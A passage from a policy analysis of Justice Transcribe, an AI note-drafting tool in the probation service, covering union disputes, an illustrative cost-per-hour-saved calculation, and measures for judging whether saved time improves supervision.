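The probation unions' main complaints are about workload, staffing and pay. Napo, the probation officers' union, held an indicative ballot on workloads in 2026 and submitted a pay claim for 2026-27 with Unison and GMB/SCOOP. By September it was holding a formal ballot on industrial action, according to Napo Magazine (2026), and had won the Trades Union Congress's backing on collective bargaining, staffing and workloads.

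A union has also called for probation to be taken out of civil service control. Civil Service World's *Union calls for probation to be taken out of civil service control* reports the government's response that it is fixing the service's problems with a record £700 million funding increase. The money will pay for tagging and supervising more people as well as relieving existing staff.

None of this means that staff oppose Justice Transcribe. An officer can give the tool five stars and still vote for industrial action, because saving 50 minutes a week is not enough to fix an impossible workload. So the tool's high ratings don't show that staff are content with the reforms around it.

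The evidence on how the unions see AI comes mostly from management. Barton told MPs that people who had the new digital tools were very positive about them, but that there was "a bit of chatter in the background" about what AI would mean for the service. HMPPS met the unions at least fortnightly to discuss the programme and had given them commitments on what AI would and would not mean for probation, but Barton did not tell the committee what those commitments were. A promise that HMPPS won't use the saved time to justify larger caseloads would be particularly relevant, given what officials said about caseloads at the same hearing.

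On 25 September 2026 HMPPS shut down its Workload Measurement Tool, the system behind the 118% figure. Napo strongly opposed the decision and told members to save their final workload data before it disappeared. HMPPS had some reason to replace the system, which in 2025 was still using old assumptions about how long tasks take. But shutting it down six months after the national rollout of Justice Transcribe makes it harder to compare workloads before and after the rollout. HMPPS could reduce this problem by keeping the old data and recalculating them with whatever method it uses next.

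### What an hour costs

The ministry does not appear to have published what Justice Transcribe costs to build or run. Its data releases give hours but no pounds, and so does the forecast. A fair calculation would be:

cost per hour saved = (yearly share of development + running costs + training and support) / net hours saved a year

Running costs include the developers who maintain the tool, the speech recognition and language model services, data storage and security. The ministry should also include the cost of auditing the notes for errors. It should subtract the time officers spend checking and correcting drafts from the hours saved.

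The table uses an invented total cost of £5 million a year, with staff summarising 2.5 million meetings, roughly the rate in summer 2026.

| Net minutes saved per meeting | Hours a year | Full-time posts | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 208,000 | 130 | £24 |
| 10 | 417,000 | 260 | £12 |
| 15 | 625,000 | 390 | £8 |

In this example the tool costs £2 a meeting. If an officer's time costs HMPPS £30 an hour, also an assumption, a minute costs 50p and the tool breaks even if it saves four minutes a meeting. A tool like this could be good value even if the ten-minute assumption is far too high. But this calculation counts every saved minute as useful work. If the tool saves ten minutes a meeting but half of that time produces no useful work, each useful hour costs £24 instead of £12.

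The calculation also doesn't show that the ministry can spend less. Public bodies usually call a saving "cashable" only if it lets them cut spending. At £30 an hour, the 450,000 hours are worth £13.5 million, less than 4% of the £356 million the ministry has to save over the spending review period. The National Audit Office says the ministry intends to make those savings partly through digital reform. To make the £13.5 million cashable, the ministry would have to cut probation posts or leave vacancies unfilled in a service that is trying to recruit. If it uses the hours for better supervision, it can't also count them towards the £356 million.

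### Signs of a real gain

The most direct measure is contact time, the number of minutes officers spend with each person. Justice Transcribe may already hold much of the data, since a recording is roughly as long as the meeting. If officers were using saved time for longer conversations, recordings should have got longer as each officer got used to the tool. HMPPS could check this without listening to the recordings. It would also need the number of meetings per person, in case longer meetings only made up for fewer of them, and it should report the results by risk level.

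Overdue work should also fall fairly quickly. HMPPS could publish the number of overdue sentence plans and risk assessments each month, and how late they are. A smaller backlog would be a more meaningful improvement if quality held up, because an officer can clear a backlog by writing worse assessments.

It would be hard to tell from staff turnover whether Justice Transcribe had made the job more bearable, because turnover was already falling. James McEwen, the chief executive of HMPPS, told MPs in December 2025 that 8.5% of probation staff were leaving each year, a percentage point lower than in March. The rate for Probation Officers had fallen by 1.2 points to 6%. Most regions did not yet have the tool, so it can't have caused much of the fall. A further fall in 2026 might only continue the trend, and a new pay deal or a strike could easily hide the tool's effect.

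Inspection scores have the same problem, because their recent gains also came mostly before the rollout. Kim Thornden-Edwards, the chief probation officer, told the committee that six of the 12 regions had improved at assessing and planning for risk over the previous year, and ten at managing it. HM Inspectorate of Probation could still judge whether officers better understand the people they supervise and act on what they hear, which HMPPS's data can't show.

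Reoffending matters most to the public. The ministry puts its social and economic cost at £20.9 billion a year for adults, so even a tiny reduction would be worth many times what the tool costs. But the official figures cover offences committed within a year and allow another six months for cases to reach court, so figures for people who started supervision in spring 2026 can't be complete before late 2027. By then the earlier releases and the rest of the programme will have affected the same people. Recalls to prison would be quicker to count but hard to interpret, since an officer with more time may help one person avoid a recall and notice that another has become dangerous.

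HMPPS is already evaluating Reset using data on contact time and recalls, along with staff views on what has changed. It could evaluate Justice Transcribe in a similar way by asking officers in a trial of the ten-minute assumption to keep a short diary of the time they spend on meetings, assessments, training and unpaid evening work. If notes took ten minutes less in the weeks with the tool, the diaries would show which of those activities officers spent the saved time on.
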